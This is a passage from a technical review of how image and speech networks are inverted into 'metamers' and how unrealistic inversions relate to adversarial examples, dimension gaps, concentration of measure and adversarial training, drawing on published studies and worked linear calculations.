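Where the search ends also depends on the optimiser. Momentum only adds up earlier gradients, so in the linear case it doesn't change the endpoint. The Adam optimiser divides each pixel's update by a running estimate of the size of that pixel's gradients, which takes the search out of the row space. Suppose the network computes 2a + b from two pixels a and b, whose values are unrestricted, the target is 5, and the search starts from (0, 0). Gradient descent moves a twice as fast as b and ends at (2, 1). Adam moves both equally and ends at about (1.67, 1.67), which also matches the target.

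Adam ends at a different image from plain gradient descent, but not a more realistic one, because it scales each pixel's steps using the size of that pixel's past gradients, which contains no information about what photographs look like. Adam doesn't remove the starting noise either. If the scaling settles to fixed values, the total change to the image still lies in a space of only m dimensions, and the start determines everything else.

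Limiting pixel values can remove some noise. Suppose the two-pixel averaging network has a target of 0.95 and the search starts from (0.2, 0.8). Without limits, it would end at (0.65, 1.25). If the search clips values above 1, the second pixel stops at 1 and the first continues to 0.9, which shrinks their difference from 0.6 to 0.1. If the search started close to mid-grey, though, few pixels would reach a limit unless they changed a lot. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, use a similar step for networks that process graphs, where each node has a list of features. They give the starting features the same mean and spread as the real ones, and clip values that leave the permitted range. Even so, the inverted features look less and less like the originals as the search matches deeper layers.

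Finally, the search may stop before it reaches the fibre. It stops when the gradient Jᵀ(f(x) − y) is zero. If the m rows of J are linearly independent, this happens only when f(x) = y, so the search can get stuck away from its target only where J has rank below m. ReLU units make this common, because a unit that outputs zero also has a derivative of zero and gives J a row of zeros. Feather and colleagues found ReLU layers hard to match because starting from noise left many units at zero. During the search, they therefore treated the derivative of every unit in the matched layer as 1, even when the unit was inactive.

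### What people see in the results

The linear calculation predicts that inversions from early layers will resemble the original, because few directions are in the null space there, and that inversions from late layers will keep most of the starting noise. Feather and colleagues ran the most thorough test of what the end points look like to people.

They started every image from white noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, then ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent, limiting the length of each step to 1 and halving this limit every 3,000 steps. The search could therefore travel up to about 6,000 units, while the starting noise has a length of only about 19, so any noise that remained was not due to the limit on step length.

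The test for a good match used a million random pairs of training examples. Metamers also had to have the same class as the original, and very few passed the first test but failed this one.

The image task used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on the icon for its category. In an earlier laboratory version, people classified about 89% of natural images correctly. In the speech task, participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle. People had identified about 86% of natural clips in the laboratory, and guessing among the 793 words would be right about 0.1% of the time.

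People recognised the metamers from early layers, which looked or sounded much like the originals. Human recognition then fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers of the image networks. This happened in all ten standard image networks, including five trained on larger datasets, and recognition also fell sharply in both speech networks. The networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised natural images. Many of the late-layer images and sounds resembled noise. People's mistakes weren't consistent, so the images apparently didn't resemble some other object.

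Poor optimisation doesn't seem to explain this. The activations of accepted metamers often had a correlation close to 1 with those of the target, and the remaining variation in match quality didn't predict which metamers people could recognise. Different optimisation methods changed how the images looked, but people still recognised them poorly.

The calculation also predicts that searches from different starts end at different images. Shu tested this with 16 photographs and a ResNet18 classifier, using three random starts for each photograph and 2,000 steps of Adam. The features of the resulting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.958 to the target, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But the pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 to the source photograph and 0.101 to the results from other starts, even with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels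 that should have removed some noise. The results fit the linear prediction, though the searches may also have stopped in different local minima. Correlating each result with its own starting noise would test the prediction more directly.

Late-layer fibres don't contain only noise. Each includes the original photograph, but a search that starts from noise finds the part of the fibre near its starting point. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may sample the fibre unevenly, but their conclusion doesn't depend on even sampling. If a network ignored only what people ignore, every image on the fibre would be recognisable, so finding unrecognisable images, even in a biased sample, shows that the network also ignores things people notice.

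### How training changes the end point

Feather and colleagues tried several changes to how the network was trained, and some of them made the metamers much more recognisable. This suggests that matching a few thousand numbers does not inevitably produce unrecognisable metamers.

| Change to the image network | Effect on human recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised training, which uses no class labels | Better at some middle layers, near chance at the last |
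| Training on photographs with altered textures | No improvement |
| Adding random perturbations in training | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better at late layers, but still below natural images |
| Filtering before each reduction in resolution | Much better at middle layers, little change at the last |

In adversarial training, the network learns from images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues had already compared visualisations from standard and adversarially trained networks, but Feather and colleagues measured whether people could recognise the generated images. All five adversarially trained image networks gave more recognisable metamers than their standard counterparts. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so the benefit didn't come simply from training on noisy images.

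The speech networks gave similar results in most cases. Adversarial training helped more when it perturbed the output of the simulated cochlea instead of the sound wave, but even then, late-layer metamers were harder to recognise than natural speech.

Networks that resist adversarial examples better don't necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognition had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that were about equally robust. People recognised metamers much more easily from the version that filtered its signals before reducing their resolution than from the version that began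 with a simulation of the brain's primary visual cortex.

These comparisons also separate the two sources of noise in the linear example. Adversarial training doesn't change the number of features in a layer, so it doesn't lower the minimum dimension of the fibre. It could raise the rank of the Jacobian, but a simpler explanation is that it changes the directions in which the features respond. A robust network would then be more like the example that averages blocks of pixels, and a standard network more like the example with random rows.

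A smoothness penalty acts directly on the pixels, so it can remove starting noise even in directions that don't affect the features. When Feather and colleagues added the penalties of Mahendran and Vedaldi to the search on a standard AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, but fewer than with adversarial training and far fewer than natural images. The match to the target also tended to get worse. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first ReLU layer passed the test for a good match. The limited improvement in recognition suggests that leftover noise isn't the only problem. Removing the noise would not restore the photograph's missing content or remove any unnatural patterns that the gradients add.

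### Matching several networks at once

Feather and colleagues also found that other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. This suggests that much of each network's invariance is specific to that network. If so, an image that matches the original's representations in several networks at once should be more recognisable, because it can differ from the original only in ways to which all of them are invariant.

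Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search started from faint noise around mid-grey. It reduced the mismatch for one network for ten steps, then moved on to the next, and repeated the cycle thousands of times. One group of networks consisted of four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18). Other groups contained vision transformers or adversarially trained networks. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

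To score the results, they measured how often about 25 other networks assigned a metamer to the right one of 16 classes. The average for late layers was 42%, while most of their earlier attempts had scored below 20%. The groups of convolutional networks did well with or without adversarial training, but a single VGG19's images quickly became unrecognisable at deeper layers.

They also drew 100 random groups of two to ten networks and matched their middle layers. The average score was 75%, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular combination of networks.

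Lukas and colleagues describe the images as recognisable, but they measured this with networks, not human participants. Feather and colleagues found that network and human scores agree closely, but many of the networks that did the scoring here had designs similar to those that produced the images, and may share their weaknesses. The single-network comparison used VGG19, which wasn't in the group of four, so a fairer test would invert each of the four alone, with the same settings.

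### Why extra networks might help

Matching the final features of more networks only slightly narrows the choice of images, so this narrowing explains little of why more networks help. Matching 2,048 features in each of four networks imposes 8,192 constraints, and the set of images that satisfy them all still has at least 142,336 dimensions. In the linear case, 94.6% of the starting noise would survive, compared with 98.6% for one network.

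The layers that Lukas and colleagues matched may restrict the image more than this. About 80% of the way through ResNet-50, a layer can have 200,704 values (1,024 features at each of 14 × 14 positions), which is more than the image has. These values depend on each other, so the rank could be much lower, but we can't assume that the fibre is as large as it is at the final features. Even so, adversarial training results show that recognition can improve a great deal without adding features.

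A better explanation is that the networks respond to the same important features of a photograph but differ in almost everything else they respond to. Suppose four networks all respond to one direction with singular value σ, and only one of them responds to another direction with the same σ. Summing the four losses makes the gradient four times as strong in the shared direction. By the time the error in the other direction has halved, only about 6% of the error remains in the shared direction. Alternating between networks has much the same effect if the steps are small.

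In the linear case, this changes only the speed of the search, because both errors eventually reach zero. In a real network, the early steps also affect which part of the fibre the search reaches, so moving first in shared directions could lead to a different image. Matching several networks also rules out some images. A pattern that produces dog features in AlexNet because of some quirk will probably not produce the right features in ConvNeXt, but the original photograph matches every network by definition.

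Lukas and colleagues give a similar explanation, that matching several networks favours what the task requires over what is peculiar to each one. The transformer results show that adding networks isn't enough. Four standard vision transformers together produced images that looked unnatural and were hard for other networks to recognise. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks still often failed to recognise them. Perhaps the transformers share more of their peculiarities, so matching several would not cancel these out. Lukas and colleagues instead suggest that transformers preserve natural textures but miss details that other networks need.

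The natural-looking images from robust transformers also show that a network's score for an image can differ from how realistic the image looks. Judging these images only by other networks' scores would make them seem further from the data manifold than they look.

### Using the original image's own forward pass

All of these methods search for an image that matches a target. Shu proposes replacing the search with a single backward pass, which also uses the activations and derivatives that the network computed for the original photograph.

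The method runs the photograph through the network, then works backwards from the chosen features one block of layers at a time. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by Jᵀ, the transpose of the block's Jacobian, which gives the sensitivity of the features to the block's input but doesn't reconstruct that input. In the linear case, where y = Ap, multiplying by the transpose gives Aᵀy = AᵀAp. This scales each singular component of the photograph p by its squared singular value and removes the null-space component.

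To correct this, Shu uses 4,096 training images to fit a linear map for each block that turns the backpropagated vector into an estimate of the block's input. A second map then reduces the remaining error. It uses the derivatives to predict what the estimate would produce at the next block, and backpropagates the difference between that prediction and the values already estimated there. Because the maps are fitted to real images, they can also fill in content that usually accompanies the features, which plain gradient descent can't do.

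On the 16 photographs from the earlier comparison, the resulting images had a pixel similarity of 0.939 to the source, compared with 0.035 for the search. Once the maps were fitted, each image took about 0.14 seconds instead of 24. In a separate test on ResNet18, backpropagation without the maps gave a similarity of 0.0002.

Most of the resemblance comes from the photograph's own forward pass, even though this looks like a far better inversion. Shu tested this by combining the features of one photograph with the derivatives from another. On ResNet18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 to the photograph that supplied the derivatives and 0.034 to the one that supplied the features. Derivatives can carry information about a photograph through, for example, the on-off pattern of the ReLU units, which depends on the image.

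The features have some influence on the output. If they are all zero, the output is blank, and selecting different features from the same photograph gives different outputs. Changing the features had a larger effect on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, than on ResNet18, but ViT-B/32's output still followed the photograph that supplied the derivatives.

Shu's method is meant to identify which structures in a known photograph a feature picked out as the network processed it, whereas a search for a matching image looks for inputs that could have produced a representation. Shu says the aim isn't to reconstruct the photograph from its features, and doesn't treat similarity to the photograph as a measure of correctness. The method can help explain a network's decision about a particular photograph, but it can't show whether a representation alone leads back to the data manifold, because it needs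 the photograph as a starting point.

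## Are adversarial examples and unrealistic inversions the same phenomenon?

Adversarial examples and unrealistic inversions share a cause, but they aren't the same phenomenon. An adversarial example differs so little from a real image that people may not notice, yet the network's output changes greatly. An unrealistic inversion has almost exactly the same representation as a photograph but looks nothing like one. A network that responds strongly to steps off the data manifold makes both easy to produce. However, unrealistic inversions also contain noise that the network ignores, and some adversarial examples lie on the manifold.

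### Two searches over the same pixels

Both searches use gradients to change an image while the network's weights stay fixed. An attack starts from a real image x₀ and looks for the smallest change v that alters the output:

minimise ‖v‖ such that the class of x₀ + v differs from the class of x₀

An adversarial attack can't turn a photograph into static, because the perturbation v has to stay small. Inversion has no limit on how far the image may be from real ones, so if it starts from static, nothing makes the result look like a photograph.

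A change to an image can lie along the manifold or off it, and the network may or may not respond to it. This gives four cases:

| Direction of the change | The network responds | The network does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Along the manifold | Ordinary changes of content; on-manifold adversarial examples | Excessive invariance |
| Off the manifold | Off-manifold adversarial examples; patterns that gradients add to an inversion | Starting noise left in an inversion |

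A change to an input is adversarial only if the network responds to it. Noise from the starting input that lies in the null space isn't adversarial, because removing it would leave the representation unchanged. A shared explanation of adversarial examples and unrealistic inversions can therefore cover only the patterns that the network's gradients add to an inversion.

In their work on inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that a representation can be stable for natural images and still be easy to attack, because adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. On this account, attacks move images off the data manifold.

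### An attack that is also an inversion

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, ran a search that is both an attack and an inversion. They took two unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and looked for an image with the guide's representation that stayed close to the source:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(x_guide)‖² such that no pixel value of x differs from x_source by more than δ

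The first part is the usual inversion loss without an image prior, and the second is an attacker's limit, δ, on how much the image can change. δ is usually set to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which makes the change very hard to see.

The main network was CaffeNet, an early image classifier that takes 154,587 pixel values and has 4,096 features in the layer usually used for matching. In a test on 100 random pairs, the network never put the altered image in the source's class, and put it in the guide's class in 95% of cases, even though the search did not use class labels. The representations also moved close to their targets. In another test on 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases.

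The altered image's representation also looked normal, lying close to a flat surface that Sabour and colleagues fitted to the representations of photographs near the guide. This wasn't true of attacks that aimed only to change the class. So an image can look identical to one photograph while its representation is typical of a quite different one. Salman and colleagues later found the same in ImageBind.

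Sabour and colleagues then inverted the altered images' representations using Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. Inversions from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) reports a similar check using a generative model that produces images from representations. Attacks greatly affected the results for a network trained on class labels, but networks trained without labels seemed more robust.

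The linear calculation for inversion suggests why such small changes are enough. For a linear network with random rows, the distance from the source to the nearest image with the guide's 4,096 features is only √(4,096/154,587), or about 16%, of the distance from the source to the guide. But this can't be the full explanation, because when Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source, the search closed only about a fifth of the distance to the guide's representation. Changes in the Jacobian as the image moves must therefore help the real search.

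This attack also works on untrained networks. With δ = 10, the search left on average 12% of the original distance in the trained network, 12% in an untrained one with random orthogonal weights, and 26% in one with ordinary random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies the same kind of vulnerability theoretically. Any explanation based entirely on what networks learn from data is therefore incomplete.

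### Why a network responds to steps off the manifold

Suppose all the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and a unit computes the score w·x from its weights w. For one training example, the gradient of the training loss L is

∂L/∂w = L′(w·x) x

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Each update to w is therefore a multiple of a training input, or a sum of such multiples. Since training inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, the updates have none either.

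We can split w into a part within the subspace, w_∥, and a part perpendicular to it, w_⊥. Training changes w_∥ and leaves w_⊥ at its random initial value. w_⊥ has no effect on real data, because w_⊥·x = 0, so a test on ordinary images won't reveal it. But when an input moves off the subspace by a step v, the score changes by w_⊥·v.

Starting noise in the image survives inversion in a linear network for the same reason, though here the noise is in the weights.

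For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528. If each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, a typical input has a length of √150,528, or about 388. A common initialisation draws each weight with variance 1/d, so w has a length close to 1. If k is small, nearly all of that length comes from w_⊥, the part perpendicular to the data. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and training has raised a photograph's score to 5. A step of length 5 against w_⊥ reduces the score to about zero, and a slightly longer one changes the answer. A step of length 5 is about 1.3% of the input's length. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical change to a pixel value is about 0.003, which is less than the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file with 256 levels.

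Changing the score by moving along the data takes a much longer step. Suppose the data vary equally in k = 43 directions, the highest nearest-neighbour estimate for ImageNet, and the scores of photographs have a standard deviation of 5. Then w_∥ has a length of about 0.085, and reducing a score from 5 to zero takes a step of about 59. That is 15% of the input's length and almost twelve times as long as the step off the manifold.

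The same network gives an unrealistic inversion. Suppose a search starts from a blank image and looks for one with a score of 5. It moves along w, and only 0.7% of the squared length of w lies along the data. After a step of about 5, it stops at an image that consists almost entirely of the pattern w_⊥, which is the attack's perturbation with its sign reversed and not added to a photograph. In this example, the attack and the inversion exploit the same weakness. If the search starts from noise, the final image also contains noise from the starting image, which the attack doesn't have.

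### The effect of weight decay

Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises large weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, it multiplies w_⊥ by 1 − ηλ at each training step. The data contribute nothing to the gradient along w_⊥, so after T steps the length of w_⊥ is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its initial value.

Suppose η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. After 100,000 training steps, 37% of w_⊥ remains, and the attack in the example needs a length of about 13.6 instead of 5, which is still only 3.5% of the input's length. The attack would have to be as long as the input only after about 435,000 training steps. Starting with smaller weights has the same effect immediately. If decay or a small start removes w_⊥, an inversion from a blank image has to move along the data, so its result should be more realistic. If the inversion starts from noise instead, neither change would remove that noise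 from the image.

### From one unit to a trained network

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the effect survives in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They assume that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that training changes only the first layer. At any point in the subspace, the gradient of the output has a perpendicular part whose length is, with high probability, at least

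√(a(d − k) / 2d)

where a is the share of hidden units that are active. If half the units are active and k is much smaller than d, this is about 0.5. A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, since ReLU units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore also construct a perturbation directly. They find a single perpendicular direction that can change the network's answer for every input in the subspace, with only the length of the step depending on the input.

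The proof needs far more perpendicular directions than hidden units. For a 224 × 224 image, its condition allows only about 200 units, far fewer than in practical networks. The bound on the step length is also large. If a quarter of the units are active and work against the current answer, the bound is about 45 times the network's output, so an output of 5 gives a step of 226, which would be plainly visible. The bound's scaling matters more than its size. For a fixed output, the bound stays roughly constant as the input dimension d grows, while the length of an input grows with √d.

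Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made both perpendicular and unrestricted attacks harder. The smaller weights had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, as the derivation predicts.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that leftover initial weights are the main cause. If training continues until it converges, the learned part of the weights grows until the initial part is negligible. They propose that networks also learn to respond off the manifold. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random shift perpendicular to the main signal. These shifts help predict the class, so training builds them into the weights, where they act like extra constants added to the score. An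 attacker can then reverse the shifts.

They prove that a two-layer ReLU network, with both layers trained to convergence, classifies new data correctly with high probability but remains open to attack. The theorem assumes nearly perpendicular cluster centres and little noise. As the dimension gap d − k grows, the bound on the size of the off-manifold attack shrinks and then levels off in Euclidean length, while the largest change to any single pixel shrinks towards zero. The bounds for attacks along the data don't vanish by either measure, though in Euclidean length these attacks can be slightly shorter than the off-manifold ones. On this account, a dimension gap helps an attacker mainly by spreading the change thinly over many pixels.

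Simulations by Haldar and colleagues support the broad claim. With the intrinsic dimension fixed at 100, increasing the ambient dimension reduced the share of an unrestricted attack that lay along the data manifold. Weight decay and small initial weights improved robustness only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights left over from initialization are the only cause. However, Melamed and colleagues used different data, which had no perpendicular shifts for the network to learn.

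Photographs don't fit either model exactly. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% lies in directions where training still changes the weights, but only weakly. A curved k-dimensional manifold can also extend through many more than k directions, as a coiled wire extends through three dimensions. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

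### Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Other arguments, which don't depend on how a network learns, rest on *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. Suppose it makes mistakes on 1% of the inner sphere. Each coordinate of a random point on this sphere has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so almost all points lie near the equator, whichever axis defines it. To keep the mistakes as far as possible from other points, one would gather them in a cap around a pole. But a cap that contains 1% of the points must reach down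 to a height of about 2.33/√n above the equator. The average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

up to a constant factor, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. It applies to every classifier with that error rate, whatever its design.

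Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the probability density of a class is never above U, and the classifier assigns that class to less than half of all possible images. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

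1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

in the form used by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. If images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values, U would be 1, and 99.3% of them would be misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Opposite corners of this space are 388 apart.

But the result depends heavily on U. If a class fills a slightly smaller cube, with each pixel value limited to 90% of its full range, U is about e^15,860 and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 71. For data on a manifold of zero volume, U is infinite and there is no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest first adding a little noise to each image so that the data have some volume.

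*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in small regions. A robust classifier may therefore exist for low-dimensional data, although the dimension gap makes ordinary training less likely to find one.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the geometric argument on real images. They used a region containing a given share of the images to represent a classifier's mistakes, and searched for the region with the fewest other images within distance ε. If almost every image were within ε of even the best region, no classifier with that error rate could be robust. For most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found regions that would allow much greater robustness than the best networks had achieved. Concentration of measure therefore can't be the only reason these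 networks are vulnerable. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes later estimates that support this conclusion.

The two-sphere study contains a similar comparison for MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that holds 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, but the average distance from a digit to the network's nearest mistake was only 1.3.

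These measurements may overstate how robust a classifier could be. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that they ignore the labels, so the best region might consist of images that no sensible classifier would get wrong. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry is "likely not by itself" enough to explain practical adversarial examples.

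If concentration holds, a random starting image for inversion is already close to every large class region, so a search for a class could stop while the image still looks like noise. This argument applies less to matching a representation, because the set of inputs that share a representation (a fibre) has no volume in input space.

### What happens when only the resolution changes

Higher resolution adds pixels but little content, so it widens the dimension gap. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that if no classifier can resist changes of length ε on the original digits, none can resist changes of length bε when each block is b pixels wide. The image's length also grows by a factor of b, so the best possible robustness relative to that length stays the same.

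Ordinary networks nevertheless became far easier to fool at the larger sizes. After adversarial training, robustness scaled roughly as the theorem predicts, so the extra vulnerability must come from ordinary training. This vulnerability fits the dimension-gap account well, because the differences between pixels within a block are exactly perpendicular to the data. At 56 × 56 pixels, 2,352 of the 3,136 dimensions are perpendicular in this way. Training never changes the weights along them, at least in a first layer without shared weights.

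Dimension isn't the only thing that affects vulnerability. Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost as many coordinates. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety within each class of photographs.

Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits and found that attacks needed smaller changes as the borders grew, until the effect levelled off. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. Between 64 × 64 and 320 × 320 pixels, the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 99% at each resolution, but attacks with the same per-pixel limit succeeded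 more often at higher resolutions.

The broadest test is by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026), who shrank high-resolution images to several sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size, including some designed to be robust. Attacks became easier as resolution increased, even though each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what most concentration arguments assume. Forcing a specific wrong class took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong class, and the difference shrank as resolution increased. This is relevant to inversion because it also aims at a specific target, although a representation is a much stricter target than a class.

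The results match the dimension-gap prediction but don't establish the mechanism. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the interaction between geometry and data or the design of the networks. A direct test would measure the first-layer weights perpendicular to the data at each resolution and check whether shrinking them removes the trend.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

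In the two-sphere experiment, Gilmer and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples without leaving the data manifold. After each step, their attack moved the point back to its original sphere, so its true class couldn't change. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The attack still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

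A dimension gap can't explain these mistakes. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so there is only one perpendicular direction at each point, and the attack wasn't allowed to use it. Gilmer and colleagues trace the problem to rare errors that lie close to typical points. These errors aren't inevitable, since *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies this dataset almost perfectly even under attack.

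In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue that ordinary attacks on image classifiers produce inputs that leave the data manifold, whereas on-manifold adversarial examples are errors on realistic inputs, which better generalisation should reduce.

How much this matters for photographs depends on their intrinsic dimension. The attack of Gilmer and colleagues found no mistakes when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions. Nearest-neighbour estimates for ImageNet are below that, whereas the higher values suggested by diffusion models are not. (The search can miss mistakes, and photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so this is only a rough guide.)

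If on-manifold errors are common, keeping an inversion on the manifold won't guarantee a correct result. The search could end at a realistic image that matches the target representation but has different content, much like the images Jacobsen and colleagues constructed.

### Predictive features that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations are meaningful to the task, because photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that small changes can reverse. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using these *non-robust features*, even if people can't see them.

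Their main evidence comes from training on images that look mislabelled. They altered each image slightly until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. An altered dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog to people. A new network trained on these images nevertheless did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The perturbations must therefore have contained information useful for classifying real images, which leftover random weights can't supply.

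On this account, an unrealistic inversion would contain genuine evidence of the class in a form that people can't recognise. Other networks trained on similar data should then recognise it better than people do. Feather and colleagues' late-layer metamers don't fit this prediction, because other networks generally failed to recognise them too.

The transfer of attacks between networks is also mixed evidence. Other networks misclassified 54% of Sabour and colleagues' altered images on average, though some of these may have been ordinary mistakes. If the perturbation contained features of the guide that all the networks use, the other networks should have assigned the images to the guide's class, but they usually didn't. Non-robust features also can't explain why the same attack works on untrained networks.

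The account may still be right about attacks that only change the class, which can succeed by adding a few predictive patterns. Matching a whole representation means reproducing thousands of values, many of them specific to one network. The relabelling experiment could also test inversions, by training a new network on metamers labelled with the classes of their original photographs and testing it on real photographs. High accuracy would show that the metamers contain predictive features and not only patterns specific to one network.

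### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how a classifier's decision boundary, the surface where it switches from one class to another, might form during training. The boundary first moves close to the data manifold and runs almost parallel to it. It then bends gently away from the training images, in opposite directions for the two classes. Because these bends, or dimples, are shallow, the boundary stays just above or below each image, and a short step perpendicular to the manifold crosses it.

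A sheet of paper with red and blue dots illustrates the idea. A vertical wall between the colours would have to follow a complicated path across the sheet. A nearly flat second sheet can separate them more easily by passing slightly above the red dots and slightly below the blue ones. But then a red dot only has to rise a little to cross to the blue side.

Melamed and colleagues present their theorem as support for this picture in the special case of a flat manifold, but the mechanisms differ. Leftover weights come from initialisation, so weight decay should remove them, whereas training creates the dimples as the network learns to classify the data. Weight decay helped only modestly in the experiments of Haldar and colleagues, which fits learned dimples somewhat better. Haldar and colleagues also regard their results as consistent with the dimple model.

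If the decision boundary has dimples, the gradient at a photograph points almost straight off the manifold. An inversion that starts from a photograph should therefore reach its target after a short step and still look like that photograph, as in the experiments of Sabour and colleagues. The dimple model predicts much less about an inversion that starts from static, because it describes the boundary near the data. It also describes a boundary between classes, which can't determine the thousands of separate values in a representation.

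### Robustness and realistic inversions can come apart

Feather and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust to adversarial attacks, but whose metamers were not equally recognisable. This contradicts the idea that an unrealistic inversion is just an adversarial example without a distance limit, because equally robust networks should then give equally realistic inversions.

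Robustness tests measure how a network responds to small changes to real images. Inversion from noise also depends on which changes the network ignores and how it responds to inputs far from any real image. Two networks can therefore be equally robust to small changes but leave very different amounts of noise in an inverted image.

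## Why do adversarially trained networks give more realistic inversions?

Adversarial training changes which directions in pixel space a network is sensitive to. The gradients used for inversion then follow the structure of photographs more closely and add less unnatural pattern, which probably explains much of why people recognise metamers from robust networks more easily. The result can still look unrealistic, because a robust network can be insensitive to most of the noise in a random starting image, and inversion leaves that noise in place.

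### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over training images x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that a small change δ to each image can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each training step therefore begins with its own short search, which takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it moves further than ε from the original. The training procedure then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly.

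In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks this way on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. They used ε = 3 and seven steps per image. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each pixel value by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of 256 brightness levels.

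| ResNet-50 | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack (ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Restricted ImageNet | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Robust, Restricted ImageNet | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| Standard, ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust, ImageNet | 57.9% | 35.2% |

On ImageNet, robustness costs 18 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

### Inverting a robust network

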